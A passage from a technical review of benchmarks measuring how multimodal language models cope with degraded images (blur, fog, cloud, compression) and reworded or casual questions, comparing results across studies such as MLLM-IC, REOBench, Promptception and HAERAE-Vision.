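*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced another broad test, MLLM-IC. It tests each of 34 abilities, such as recognizing objects or reasoning about a scene, under 40 kinds of degradation, so it can be used to compare which abilities suffer most. On a smaller version with 50 questions per ability, the average accuracy of 11 models fell from 65.0% on clean images to 60.1% on degraded ones (Appendix). The table breaks down the results by type of degradation.

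| Degradation | Average accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1% | 9.9 |
| Compression | 56.2% | 8.8 |
| Texture changes (such as sharpening) | 56.7% | 8.3 |
| Noise | 58.0% | 7.0 |
| Local changes of shape | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| Parts covered | 61.5% | 3.5 |
| Weather | 61.9% | 3.1 |
| Colour | 63.2% | 1.8 |
| Whole-image geometric changes | 63.9% | 1.1 |

Geometric changes are the mildest group in MLLM-IC, where the term covers only a single transformation applied to the whole image. Distortions of separate regions count as changes of shape. Saxena and colleagues classify elastic distortion as geometric and find it among the most harmful alterations. When whole-image changes are separated from local distortions, the two benchmarks mostly agree. Local distortion is much more harmful in both, and rotating or shearing the whole image is never among the five most harmful alterations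 that Saxena and colleagues find on MMBench.

Some of the more accurate models lose the most from blur. GPT-4o loses 16.9 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash loses 14.4, compared with 8.5 for LLaVA-1.5. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Flash does about as well on blurred images (65.3%) as LLaVA-1.5 does on clean ones (66.6%). Both closed models are now old, and Saxena and colleagues tested only open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may lose different amounts.

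Blur also affects some abilities more than others. For the open model DeepSeek-VL, going from the mildest to the most severe blur lowers performance by about 25% on recognizing objects and their parts, but by about 17% on judging spatial relationships. People can often see that one shape is above another without recognizing either, and the same may be true of these models.

### Satellite and aerial images

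Li and colleagues applied 12 degradations, each at five severities. The table shows their results for classifying 2,000 aerial scenes, averaged over the severities. GeoChat, SkySenseGPT and VHM are multimodal models for satellite images. The other three are image encoders to which Li and colleagues added a small classifier. GeoRSCLIP learned to match images with captions, while SatMAE and RVSA learned to fill in hidden parts of images (masked-image training).

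| Model | Clean | Cloud | Haze | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | Average loss over 12 degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 65.85% | 65.26% | 64.54% | 63.32% | 48.68% | 4.13 |
| SkySenseGPT | 87.35% | 87.91% | 87.71% | 84.78% | 63.11% | 4.61 |
| VHM | 80.60% | 80.67% | 79.55% | 78.81% | 59.74% | 3.88 |
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | 97.40% | 96.45% | 96.00% | 96.09% | 71.03% | 5.59 |
| SatMAE | 72.05% | 59.58% | 28.31% | 71.33% | 63.85% | 12.19 |
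| RVSA | 84.60% | 77.33% | 49.19% | 53.53% | 23.45% | 29.35 |

The five multimodal models in the full test lose 3.9 to 5.0 points on average, and the five masked-image models lose 12.2 to 29.4. Li and colleagues argue that learning from captions leads a model to focus on the meaning of a scene, while learning to fill in hidden parts of an image makes it depend on local detail that degradation easily destroys.

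The comparison is not entirely even, because the masked-image models have a classifier trained on clean aerial scenes and the multimodal models don't. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since RemoteCLIP, another model that learned from captions, loses 5.62 points without such a classifier and 5.13 with one. The gap narrows on other tasks. In object detection, masked-image models lose 5.5 to 8.5 points and caption-trained ones lose 5.5 to 6.4.

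Motion blur lowers the multimodal models' scene classification scores by 17 to 24 points, far more than any other degradation in the test. Gaussian blur of a similar width lowers GeoChat's score by only 2.5 points. The two blurs have more similar effects on other tasks. In question answering, for example, GeoChat loses 2.6 points under motion blur and 0.8 under Gaussian blur, and in visual grounding it loses 2.1 and 2.4. Image size may explain part of this, since a blur 10 pixels long covers 4% of the width of a 256-pixel scene but only 2% of the 512-pixel images in the question set. The program may also have blurred the classification images in an unusual way. Until someone repeats the test, the 17-point loss is weak evidence of how motion blur affects performance in general.

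Cloud has the opposite pattern. It barely affects the multimodal models' scene classification but does more damage when the task depends on particular objects:

| Task | GeoChat: clean to cloudy | VHM: clean to cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 65.85% to 65.26% | 80.60% to 80.67% |
| Question answering | 56.63% to 54.82% | 61.72% to 61.07% |
| Visual grounding | 18.96% to 16.54% | 37.20% to 35.29% |

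GeoChat loses less than 1% of its correct scene labels under cloud but about 13% of its correct boxes. This makes sense because a patch of cloud can hide a ship completely but leave most of the harbour visible.

Grounding scores also fall more than question-answering scores under most other degradations. GeoGround, which is designed for grounding, falls from 75.93% on clean images to an average of 72.53%. Falcon, a smaller general model for satellite images, falls from 73.30% to 67.72%. Its worst result is 59.53% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns at most one pixel in 20 black or white. In question answering, every model loses between 0.2 and 1.6 points on average.

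Small losses in question answering may occur partly because models can answer some questions without looking closely at the image. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the images and found that many predictions by satellite models relied more on the text than on the picture.

Fu and colleagues tested 19 models on OmniEarth, which covers 28 tasks with 9,275 images. In one task, models answer ordinary questions about images with blur, noise, compression artefacts, haze or geometric distortion. In another, they judge whether an image is usable and identify conditions such as cloud, haze or snow. A model that detects heavy cloud can warn the user instead of guessing. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy fell consistently under noise and blur.

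They also included unpublished images from the Jilin-1 satellites, to reduce the chance that the test images were in the models' training data. Such overlap is a particular problem in tests of degradation, because a model may reproduce a memorized answer for a clean image but not for the same image under fog. Its clean score is then too high, and the loss from fog looks larger than it is.

### Does a worse-looking image get a worse answer?

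Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe an alteration looks only weakly predicts how much accuracy falls. In their main example, severe darkening leaves an image with only a tenth of its brightness, so that it looks almost black, but lowers the nine models' MMBench accuracy by just 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur leaves the picture easy to recognize but lowers accuracy by 8.1 points.

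The figure for darkening is less certain than the one for glass blur. A separate breakdown gives a loss of 3.99 points for the Qwen3-VL family, which can't be reconciled with the published flip rates, where only about 3.1% of the family's answers change from right to wrong. But even a loss of 4 points would be well below the 7.0 points the family loses to mild glass blur, so the comparison still holds.

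Severity predicts loss better within one kind of alteration than across different kinds. On MMBench, the share of answers that change from right to wrong rises from 1.8% at mild severity to 3.4% at medium and 6.3% at severe. The rank correlation between severity and loss averages 0.71, where 1 means that every increase in severity brings a larger loss. On MMMU-Pro, where the image matters less, the average is only 0.34.

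Saxena and colleagues also count how often a higher severity produces a smaller loss than a lower one. This happens at least once in 30% of the three-step sequences on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If the three losses came in random order, it would happen in 83% of sequences. They argue that the reversals reflect real model behaviour because every image alteration uses a fixed random seed. But fixed seeds don't remove the chance involved in choosing 869 or 532 questions. Most mild alterations cause a loss of less than a point, and the order of such small losses is often due to chance.

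Glass blur is a stronger exception, because its mildest setting does the most damage in both families in the table. The way the program defines severity may explain this. The only glass blur setting that Saxena and colleagues list is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the amount of pixel swapping stays the same, stronger smoothing may hide some of the jagged edges that the swapping leaves, which would make the "severe" version easier for a model to read.

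The test designers chose the severity levels, and Saxena and colleagues did not ask people to rate how bad the altered images looked. MLLM-IC's designers based the highest level of some degradations on whether people could still recognize the image, which is closer to a common scale. A stronger test would have people answer the same questions about the same degraded images, to show which alterations people handle easily but models don't.

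Because of the mismatch, a filter that rejects dark pictures and passes slightly distorted ones to a model would discard many images that the model can use and keep some that it can't.

### What holds across the benchmarks

The table compares similar degradations from three benchmarks. The figures are average losses in percentage points, and those for Qwen3-VL and GeoChat are averaged over severity levels. Where a benchmark has several kinds of blur or noise, the table lists the one used.

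| Degradation | Qwen3-VL, MMBench | 11 models, MLLM-IC | GeoChat, aerial scenes | GeoChat, aerial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 5.4 (zoom) | 9.9 (all kinds) | 17.2 (motion) | 2.6 (motion) |
| Noise | 2.6 (shot) | 7.0 (all kinds) | 3.5 (Gaussian) | 1.2 (Gaussian) |
| Compression | 0.3 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Haze or weather | – | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

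In the first three columns, blur reduces performance several times as much as changes in brightness, contrast or colour. Haze and weather also have fairly mild effects where figures are available. This fits the earlier point about reversibility, since darkening and haze mostly rescale brightness, while blur erases small objects and thin edges.

The last column is an exception, as changes in brightness and contrast reduce GeoChat's question-answering performance slightly more than motion blur does. At their highest level, these changes leave only a fifth of the contrast, yet they hardly affect scene classification. Many of the questions are about colours, counts and small objects, and answering them depends more on local contrast than labelling a scene does.

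Results for compression are the least consistent, at 0.3 points for Qwen3-VL and 8.8 for the models in MLLM-IC. The benchmarks use different JPEG quality settings, where lower numbers mean stronger compression. Saxena and colleagues go no lower than 20, while Li and colleagues go from 30 down to 10. The models also differ in age, and older ones generally work with smaller images. A claim that models are robust to compression therefore needs to include the quality setting and the model's name.

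An image change can lower scores substantially without removing fine detail. Inverting an image's colours keeps every edge in place but lowers the MMBench score by 10.1 points, and mild solarizing lowers scores more than medium pixelation does. Questions about colour can't account for all of this loss, because turning the image grey lowers the score by only 3.2 points. Training data probably contains few inverted photographs, so unfamiliarity may matter as much as lost information.

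SatMAE is the strongest exception to the usual pattern, in which haze does less damage than blur. It loses 43.7 points under haze and only 0.7 under Gaussian blur. SatMAE is an image encoder and not a multimodal language model, but its result shows that the effect of haze depends partly on what the encoder learned to treat as important.

In the multimodal models tested so far, blur and local distortion usually harm performance more than thin haze or ordinary changes of brightness and colour, especially when the answer depends on small objects. This pattern is not reliable enough to predict the effect on a new model or task without a test. It also doesn't cover dense cloud, which can completely hide the visual information needed to answer.

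### What synthetic degradation cannot show

In real haze, light from the scene weakens before it reaches the camera, and the sensor then adds noise. If 40% of that light reaches the camera (t = 0.4), restoring the original contrast magnifies the noise by a factor of 2.5. A program that adds haze to a finished photograph applies the haze after the noise, so it weakens the noise along with the scene. Real haze can therefore destroy more information than synthetic haze that looks the same.

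Simulations also leave out side effects. A real cloud casts a shadow on the ground, often well away from the cloud in the image. Real haze scatters blue light more than red, while a simulated white layer affects all colours equally. Drivers slow down and switch on their lights in fog, so fog changes the scene as well as how clearly it can be seen.

Most benchmarks apply one degradation at a time, but a photograph taken at dusk may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. The separate losses wouldn't add up to the combined loss, because blur can hide noise, for example, or two mild problems can together remove the last usable cue. The operator of Min and colleagues combines several effects, but its single strength value sets their proportions.

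The *Appendix* to MLLM-IC includes a small check of how realistic synthetic blur is. It uses Fréchet inception distance (FID) to compare sharp photographs, real blurred ones and synthetically blurred ones. FID measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts, and it is zero when the feature statistics match.

| Collections compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and synthetic blur | 15.9 |
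| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and synthetic blur | 26.8 |

Synthetic blur is closer to real blur than sharp images are, but its FID from real blur is still about 70% of the FID between sharp images and real blur. This supports a weaker claim than the *Appendix* makes when it calls the synthetic blur a "faithful approximation". FID also compares whole collections of images and involves no questions or answers, so it doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes on real and synthetic blur.

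Li and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the satellite tests, which cover only high-resolution optical images. They leave out radar, which penetrates cloud, and multispectral images, which record more than the three visible colour bands. An analyst facing a cloudy scene may be able to switch to another sensor or wait for the satellite's next pass, whereas the tests measure how well a model handles a poor image when it has no alternative.

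## Experiments with reworded questions, alone and with degraded images

Researchers sort rewordings by what they change, because rewording has no numerical scale of strength. Fog does have one, so a program can add it at a strength of, say, 0.45. The table gives invented examples of six kinds of change to the question "How many aircraft are on the apron?"

| What changes | Example | How the meaning could shift |
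|---|---|---|
| Spelling | How many aircarft are on the aprn? | Hardly at all, as long as the words are recognizable |
| Word choice | How many planes are on the apron? | "Planes" leaves out helicopters |
| Register | hey, how many aircraft we got on the apron | Hardly at all |
| Length | Please look at the image and tell me how many aircraft you can see on the apron. | "You can see" leaves out aircraft under cloud |
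| Omitted words | aircraft on apron? | This could be a yes/no question |
| Added digression | We flew in late and the terminal was packed. How many aircraft are on the apron? | Hardly at all, but there is more irrelevant text |

Even a change that people barely notice alters the model's input, because the model reads text as tokens. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 controlled text changes and explains that a typo can split a familiar word into rarer tokens. In Tran's examples, text-only language models that had answered a science question correctly chose a wrong option after a typo or a doubled space. Tran picked these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it happens.

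Results also depend on which part of the prompt a study rewords. A benchmark prompt usually contains a question and an instruction about how to answer it, such as "Answer with the option letter". Some studies reword only the instruction, so a model that can answer the question may still be marked wrong for answering in the wrong format.

### One question in four styles

Min and colleagues use four styles, each combining several of these changes. The naturalistic style is casual and slightly irregular, and the conversational style is longer and less direct. Shorthand notes drop function words such as "the" and "are". The persona style adds a role, urgency or other pressure.

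The table rewrites "How many small aircraft are parked on the apron east of the terminal?" in each style. These examples are also invented.

| Style | Example | Keeps | Loses or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | so how many little planes are parked on the, sorry, the apron east of the terminal | Count, size, "parked", place | Replaces "aircraft" with the narrower "planes" |
| Conversational | I was going to ask about the hangars, but never mind. There's an apron east of the terminal, and I don't need the big jets. How many small aircraft are parked there? | Count, object, size, "parked", place | Adds hangars and big jets |
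| Shorthand notes | small ac count, apron E of terminal | Count, size, place | Loses "parked", and "ac" is ambiguous |
| Persona | Ground crew here, we need room for arrivals, quickly please. How many small aircraft are parked on the apron east of the terminal? | Count, object, size, "parked", place | Adds a role, time pressure and a purpose |

Dropping "parked" from a question about the small aircraft on an apron makes no difference if all of them are parked, but it changes the answer if one is taxiing. So whether two questions are equivalent can depend on the image, and someone who compares only their wording would miss this.

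The persona style is a borderline case of rewording. Tran had a language model judge whether 313 pairs of original and altered texts meant the same. It accepted every pair in which only the formatting had changed and 74% of those with word-level changes, such as typos and synonyms. It accepted few of the texts with an added persona or emotional appeal, and Tran considers this reasonable because the addition changes the message. A model that advises ground crew on making room instead of giving them a number may be responding sensibly to what it was told.

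### How a language model rewords questions

Min and colleagues prompted the language model Qwen3.5-27B to reword each question. The prompt described the style and told the model to preserve "semantic anchors", presumably the words that specify the task, the object and the place. Nothing in this process checks that the new question has the same answer as the original. The model writes token by token, so it can produce a casual phrase that is highly probable as the next few words but drops a condition such as "parked".

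*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models go wrong when rewording text-only prompts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. People then checked whether 4,452 of the results followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The quality was uneven, and when asked only to switch the voice, the models often restructured the sentence without changing its voice, added synonyms or deleted relevant content.

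Even a small rewording that follows the instruction can change the answer to a question about an image. Replacing "of" with "for" in "results of the competition" is harmless, but replacing "on" with "by" in "aircraft on the apron" could change the count.

Chataigner and colleagues also built automatic filters to replace the human checks. The table shows the share of rewordings accepted by the filters that people had also judged valid.

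| Kind of change | Accepted rewordings that were valid |
|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6% |
| Prepositions | 88.7% |
| African American English | 82.7% |
| Synonyms | 66.6% |
| Active or passive voice | 42.6% |

More than half of the voice changes that passed the filter were therefore faulty. Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one of Tran's examples, the judge accepted a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". Tran prints only the opening words of the accepted question.

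Checking every question by hand, as Min and colleagues did, is much safer, because a person can easily spot that "east of the terminal" has become "west of the terminal" or that the requested object has disappeared from the question. At ten seconds each, checking roughly 32,000 questions (about 20,000 training examples and 12,000 test examples) would take about 90 hours.

Ambiguity is harder to catch, because someone who has just read the original question knows what "small ac count" means, while a person seeing only the shorthand might not. Checking also can't make the questions representative, because removing bad rewordings doesn't add the phrasings that real users produce but Qwen3.5-27B never generates.

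The choice of rewriter might also favour some of the tested models. Qwen3-VL-8B belongs to the same model family as the rewriter, Qwen3.5-27B, so the rewriter's phrasing may be closer to its training data than to that of GeoChat or LLaVA-1.5. Rewriting the same questions with a model from another family would test this.

### Sixty-one ways to ask for an answer

The broadest test of wording, *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), mainly varied the instructions. It tested 61 prompts on eight open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar, with 1,500 questions about images; MMMU-Pro, with 1,730 exam-style questions; and MVBench, with 4,000 questions about videos. The images, questions and options stayed the same, apart from changes to layout and one prompt that put the question in capitals.

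The baseline instruction was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." The alternatives included a misspelled version, long instructions, requests for step-by-step reasoning, assigned roles, and threats of a penalty for wrong answers. Ismithdeen and colleagues report that the choice of prompt changed accuracy by up to 15%.

The table shows the change from the baseline on MVBench, in percentage points, for each kind of prompt. The first column averages the six open models tested on this benchmark, and the other two show the smallest and largest InternVL2.5 models, with 1 billion and 38 billion parameters.

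| Change to the prompt | Six open models | InternVL2.5-1B | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled instruction | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Instruction with scrambled word order | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Question and instruction in capitals | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Stray punctuation in the instruction | −1.2 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Long instruction | −0.2 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| Whole prompt in JSON, a data format | −2.1 | −8.9 | +1.7 |
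| Warning of a penalty for mistakes | −3.8 | −23.6 | +0.4 |
| Request to compare two lines of reasoning | −7.9 | −20.8 | −1.3 |

Misspelling, scrambled word order, capitals and extra length each change the accuracy of the five larger open models by no more than 1.0 points. The large losses come from unusual formats and from instructions that ask for more than a plain answer, and the smallest model loses the most accuracy. With the penalty warning, InternVL2.5-1B falls from 60.6% to 37.0%, a drop of 23.6 points, which is well beyond the 15% in the paper's summary.

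Some of that loss may come from formatting. A program extracts the chosen letter from the model's reply, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. Ismithdeen and colleagues compared the program's choices with a human reading of the replies and found 99.7% agreement for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. Both are strong models, and weaker ones may follow the requested format less reliably.

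In the most dramatic result, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score drops from 52.2% to 19.6% when it is told to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes. This is not really a failure of robustness, because a model that followed the instruction would score lower.

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that the closed models are more sensitive to wording than the open ones, but this sensitivity includes improvement. On MMStar, GPT-4o scores 53.5% with the baseline prompt and averages 55.5% across all 61 prompts, after the best and worst tenth are removed. Many of the alternative prompts worked better for this model than the plain instruction.

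### A study that found small effects

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the degraded satellite image benchmark REOBench, found much less variation in *MMPCBench*. Their test checks whether a model points out a flaw in a request, such as a missing image or a contradiction between the picture and the text. To see whether wording affected the results, they compared their original prompt with a formal version and a concise one on 300 flawed inputs.

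The table gives the share of flawed inputs in which each model pointed out a problem.

| Model | Original | Formal | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 30.7% | 31.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.3% | 20.0% | 19.7% |

The largest change is 2.7 points, or eight of the 300 inputs. A composite score, which also rates the model's explanation and proposed remedy, changes by at most 2.9 points.

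The kind of rewording probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Li and colleagues changed only register and length, which also had little effect on the larger open models in Promptception. They tested nothing like a penalty warning or a JSON prompt. They also compared only two alternatives with the original, and the largest effect among two rewordings will usually be smaller than the largest among 60.

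Model size also matters, at least for unusual instructions, as the two InternVL2.5 models show. The MMPCBench check included no model comparable in size to one with 1 billion parameters. The tasks also differ. Li and colleagues had other language models judge free-form replies, so a model couldn't lose points for formatting an answer letter incorrectly. Pointing out a flaw is a different ability from answering a valid question, and the two may depend on wording to different degrees.

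Finally, 300 inputs are too few to detect small effects. Each score in the table has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the check can't distinguish a 1-point effect of formal or concise wording from none, though it makes a 15-point effect unlikely for these models.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. When Tran replaced words with others that people often confuse with them, each tested model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but around 50 of its answers changed. Changes that cancel out don't appear in Promptception's accuracy figures or the MMPCBench averages.

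### Typing errors and image noise

*Multimodal Large Language Model (MLLM) Noise Resistance* (2025) covers both typing errors and image noise. Its author wrote 10 text prompts and 30 image prompts, added misspellings to the text and three kinds of noise to the images, and tested LLaVA and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, which handles only text, answered the text prompts for comparison. The multimodal models performed poorly with noise, and worse than GPT-3.5.

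The author then tried to repair the inputs with a spell-checker and a standard image-denoising program, but both generally made the answers worse. This is plausible because a spell-checker can replace an unfamiliar technical term with a common word, and denoising removes fine detail along with the noise. In most of the image benchmarks described earlier, blur did more damage than noise.

The study is too small to settle either point. One changed answer shifts accuracy by 10 percentage points on the 10 text prompts and by 3.3 points on the 30 images. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its author recommends larger samples. Its summary describes separate sets of text and image prompts, so the study is not clear evidence of what happens when one input has both problems.

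### Fog and casual wording in one input

Min and colleagues put both problems into the same input. Their test set has three parts:

- 3,000 scene-classification examples from AID, a collection of aerial photographs
- about 7,000 questions from RSVQA-LRBEN, a set of questions about low-resolution satellite images
- 2,000 visual-grounding examples from GeoChat-Bench, the test set released with GeoChat

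They divided each part into four groups and reworded the questions in each group in one of the four styles. Each question therefore appears in only one style, so comparing styles also means comparing different questions. They added fog at a strength of 0.45 to every image.

The table gives the results for existing models. Accuracy, RPD and CCA are in percent, and drops are in percentage points.

| Task and model | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | RPD | CCA |
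|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scene classification** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.13 | 43.40 | 4.73 | 9.83 | 62.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.23 | 63.33 | 4.90 | 7.18 | 82.27 |
| GeoChat | 65.43 | 39.28 | 26.15 | 39.97 | 47.51 |
| RemoteReasoner | 65.37 | 54.63 | 10.74 | 16.42 | 68.10 |
| **Question answering** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.32 | 48.69 | 13.63 | 21.87 | 87.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.38 | 58.34 | 13.04 | 18.26 | 71.31 |
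| GeoChat | 80.98 | 48.97 | 32.01 | 39.53 | 72.64 |
| GeoPix | 62.76 | 54.47 | 8.29 | 13.21 | 65.91 |
| RemoteReasoner | 68.68 | 53.37 | 15.31 | 22.30 | 66.37 |
| EarthDial | 92.84 | 79.96 | 12.88 | 13.87 | 82.87 |
| **Visual grounding** | | | | | |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.20 | 45.55 | 9.65 | 17.48 | 57.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.95 | 49.35 | 4.60 | 8.53 | 59.34 |
| GeoChat | 25.15 | 7.35 | 17.80 | 70.78 | 7.74 |
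| GeoPix | 33.30 | 18.20 | 15.10 | 45.35 | 24.58 |
| RemoteReasoner | 36.85 | 27.75 | 9.10 | 24.69 | 41.56 |
| EarthDial | 31.65 | 27.60 | 4.05 | 12.80 | 27.63 |

Every model gets worse on every task, and the losses can reverse a ranking. GeoChat beats Qwen3-VL-8B by almost 10 points on clean questions but trails it by more than 9 on perturbed ones. Someone who chose between them on clean scores would pick the model that does worse on foggy images with casually worded questions.

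Min and colleagues say that models built for satellite images are often more brittle than general ones. This is true in scene classification, where both specialized models lose a larger share of their clean score than either general model. In question answering, however, GeoPix and EarthDial lose a smaller share than either general model. The evidence of brittleness is stronger for GeoChat and, to a lesser extent, RemoteReasoner than for specialized models as a group.

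Losses in question answering here range from 8.3 points for GeoPix to 32.0 for GeoChat. In REOBench, satellite models lost only 0.2 to 1.6 points on average when the images alone were degraded. The rewording is a plausible cause of the larger losses, because a question can depend on one small phrase, such as "more buildings than roads". But the two benchmarks also use different questions and images, and fog may do more harm in low-resolution images, where a building can be only a few pixels wide.

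Many RSVQA-LRBEN questions have yes/no answers, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. GeoChat and LLaVA-1.5 score close to that level on the perturbed inputs, so the drops in their scores may understate how much useful information disappeared.

Min and colleagues also show two grounding errors by RemoteReasoner. It marks a baseball field when asked for the football field on the right, and it marks too broad a region when asked for the tennis court, "only the one on the left". Loose wording could explain the tennis error, but fog could also have blurred the boundary between the courts.

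In the test with different fog strengths, Qwen3-VL-8B's grounding accuracy in very thin fog almost equals its clean score. The description of this test doesn't specify whether the questions were also reworded. If they were, the result is slight evidence that rewording barely affects the model's grounding and that most of its 4.6-point loss in the main results comes from thicker fog. If not, the test doesn't show how wording affects the model.

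### Why GeoChat loses so much more here

GeoChat's results differ sharply from those in REOBench, which added simulated cloud to the images but left the questions unchanged. The table compares the two tests and shows in brackets the share of the clean score that GeoChat lost.

| Task | Cloud alone, REOBench | Fog and rewording, Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 65.85 to 65.26 (0.9%) | 65.43 to 39.28 (40.0%) |
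| Question answering | 56.63 to 54.82 (3.2%) | 80.98 to 48.97 (39.5%) |
| Visual grounding | 18.96 to 16.54 (12.8%) | 25.15 to 7.35 (70.8%) |

Scene classification gives the fairest comparison, because both tests use the AID dataset and GeoChat's clean scores are almost equal in the two. GeoChat loses 0.6 points in one test and 26.2 in the other. Each test uses thousands of images, so chance can't explain the gap.

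Stronger image damage could explain part of it. The fog that Min and colleagues add combines several effects, while REOBench applies one degradation at a time. In REOBench, GeoChat's separate losses from cloud, haze, Gaussian blur, and changes in brightness and contrast add up to only about 6 points, though the combined effect could be much larger than the sum. GeoChat also lost 17 points from motion blur alone.

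GeoChat follows the design of LLaVA-1.5 and has the same kind of image encoder, but LLaVA-1.5 loses only 4.7 points in scene classification on the same foggy images and reworded prompts. This small drop makes it less likely that the fog leaves the encoder with too little information to recognize a scene, and suggests that GeoChat's further training on satellite tasks made it depend more on familiar images, familiar wording or both. The comparison is imperfect, since LLaVA-1.5 starts 17 points lower and may rely on coarser cues that survive the fog.

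Wording could matter especially for GeoChat because its training prompts are regular. Prompts for classification and question answering ask for a single word or phrase, and grounding requests carry a short task label. If a casual rewrite drops these parts, GeoChat may answer with a sentence instead of a word or phrase, or describe an object instead of giving a box. Someone checking the rewrite by hand might miss the problem because the question would still mean the same to a person.

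The effect on the score would then depend on how strictly the program compares answers. Min and colleagues require an exact match, after standard clean-up of the text, when they score classification answers for training. If they use the same rule for testing, "This is an airport" counts as wrong when the answer key says "airport". GeoChat's CCA in scene classification is low, at 47.51%, but it doesn't show whether the model changed the format of its answers or identified a different scene, because either would lower agreement.

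The main tables leave out the image-only and text-only conditions, so the two invented cases below would produce the same published result for GeoChat.

| Case | Clean | Fog only | Rewording only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording does most of the damage | 65 | 63 | 41 | 39 |
| The combination does most of the damage | 65 | 62 | 58 | 39 |

With all four scores, the extra loss from combining the changes is easy to calculate:

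extra loss = loss with both − loss with fog only − loss with rewording only

In the upper case, the extra loss from combining the two changes is 26 − 2 − 24 = 0 points, so the two effects add up. In the lower case, it is 26 − 3 − 7 = 16 points. A developer could concentrate on varied wording in the upper case, but would need to train or test on both changes together in the lower case. Min and colleagues already have both versions of every test image and question, so they could get the two missing scores just by running the models again.

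## Evidence from real users' questions and naturally poor images

In the tests described so far, a program usually added the fog and a language model usually wrote the casual questions. Questions from forums and photographs from people's phones seldom come with a clean version, so researchers have to create one afterwards or compare poor inputs with good ones that have different content.

### Questions from Korean forums

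*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) introduces HAERAE-Vision, a benchmark built from questions that people had posted with pictures on nine Korean websites. The sites cover everyday problems, games, science, programming and business, among other subjects. Only 0.76% of the posts passed the selection.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect posts with a question, a picture and an answer | 86,052 |
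| Remove unsafe, subjective or time-dependent questions | 43,381 |
| Remove questions that three older models answered well | 5,360 |
| Remove questions that a model answers about as well without the picture | 1,040 |
| Remove questions that human reviewers reject | 653 |

Many of the remaining questions make sense only with the picture. One user asks how to remove "this" and explains that a part stayed behind when the hook came off. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to supply the missing information, and three people checked and corrected the results. In the explicit version, the user asks how to detach the metal fitting that a white ceiling hanger left behind.

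A language model also turned each forum answer into a checklist of one to five items. GPT-5-Mini graded the models' answers, scoring each item 1, 0.5 or 0, and human reviewers largely agreed with its grades on a sample of 250. An answer that fully meets two of four items and partly meets another scores 62.5%, so a model's average isn't the share of questions it got right.

Of the 45 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did best on the original questions, though newer models have since replaced both. Choi and colleagues ran six models on the explicit versions and also tested two of those models with web search. The table gives percentage scores for four of the six.

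| Model | Original | Original with search | Explicit | Explicit with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | – | 56.7 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | – | 43.0 | – |

The explicit question helps every model, and the smallest one most. Across all six models, the share of answers with full marks rises from about 19% to 28%.

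### How much of the gain comes from wording

Choi and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the difficulty comes from what users leave out, not from the models' limits. The gains from rewriting are large, but a rewrite can describe what the picture shows as well as state what the user wants.

In one example, a user shares a screenshot and asks whether there are more baby dragons besides the three in it. The rewritten question names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who sets the task. The user's intention was already fairly clear, but without the rewrite the model would have had to recognize the game from the screenshot.

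The instructions to GPT-5.1 encourage this by letting it use details from the picture and names implied by the forum's answer, and by requiring a question that someone could answer without seeing the picture. The selection had kept only questions for which the picture mattered, so the rewriting partly undoes the selection.

The results by subject fit this explanation. Rewriting helped most in mathematics, science, coding and shopping, where words can often replace a diagram or an error message. Questions about animals and plants stayed hard, and a rewrite of those questions can't name the species without giving away the answer. However, clarifying the user's intention might also help most in the subjects that improved most, so the pattern is only suggestive.

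Even with the rewritten questions, the models still had to find the right part of the picture, and they sometimes failed. Among imperfect answers, the share that referred to the wrong part rose from 5.2% with the original questions to 16.6% with the rewrites. Choi and colleagues traced these cases and found that 87% had already been imperfect with the original question, but for other recorded reasons.

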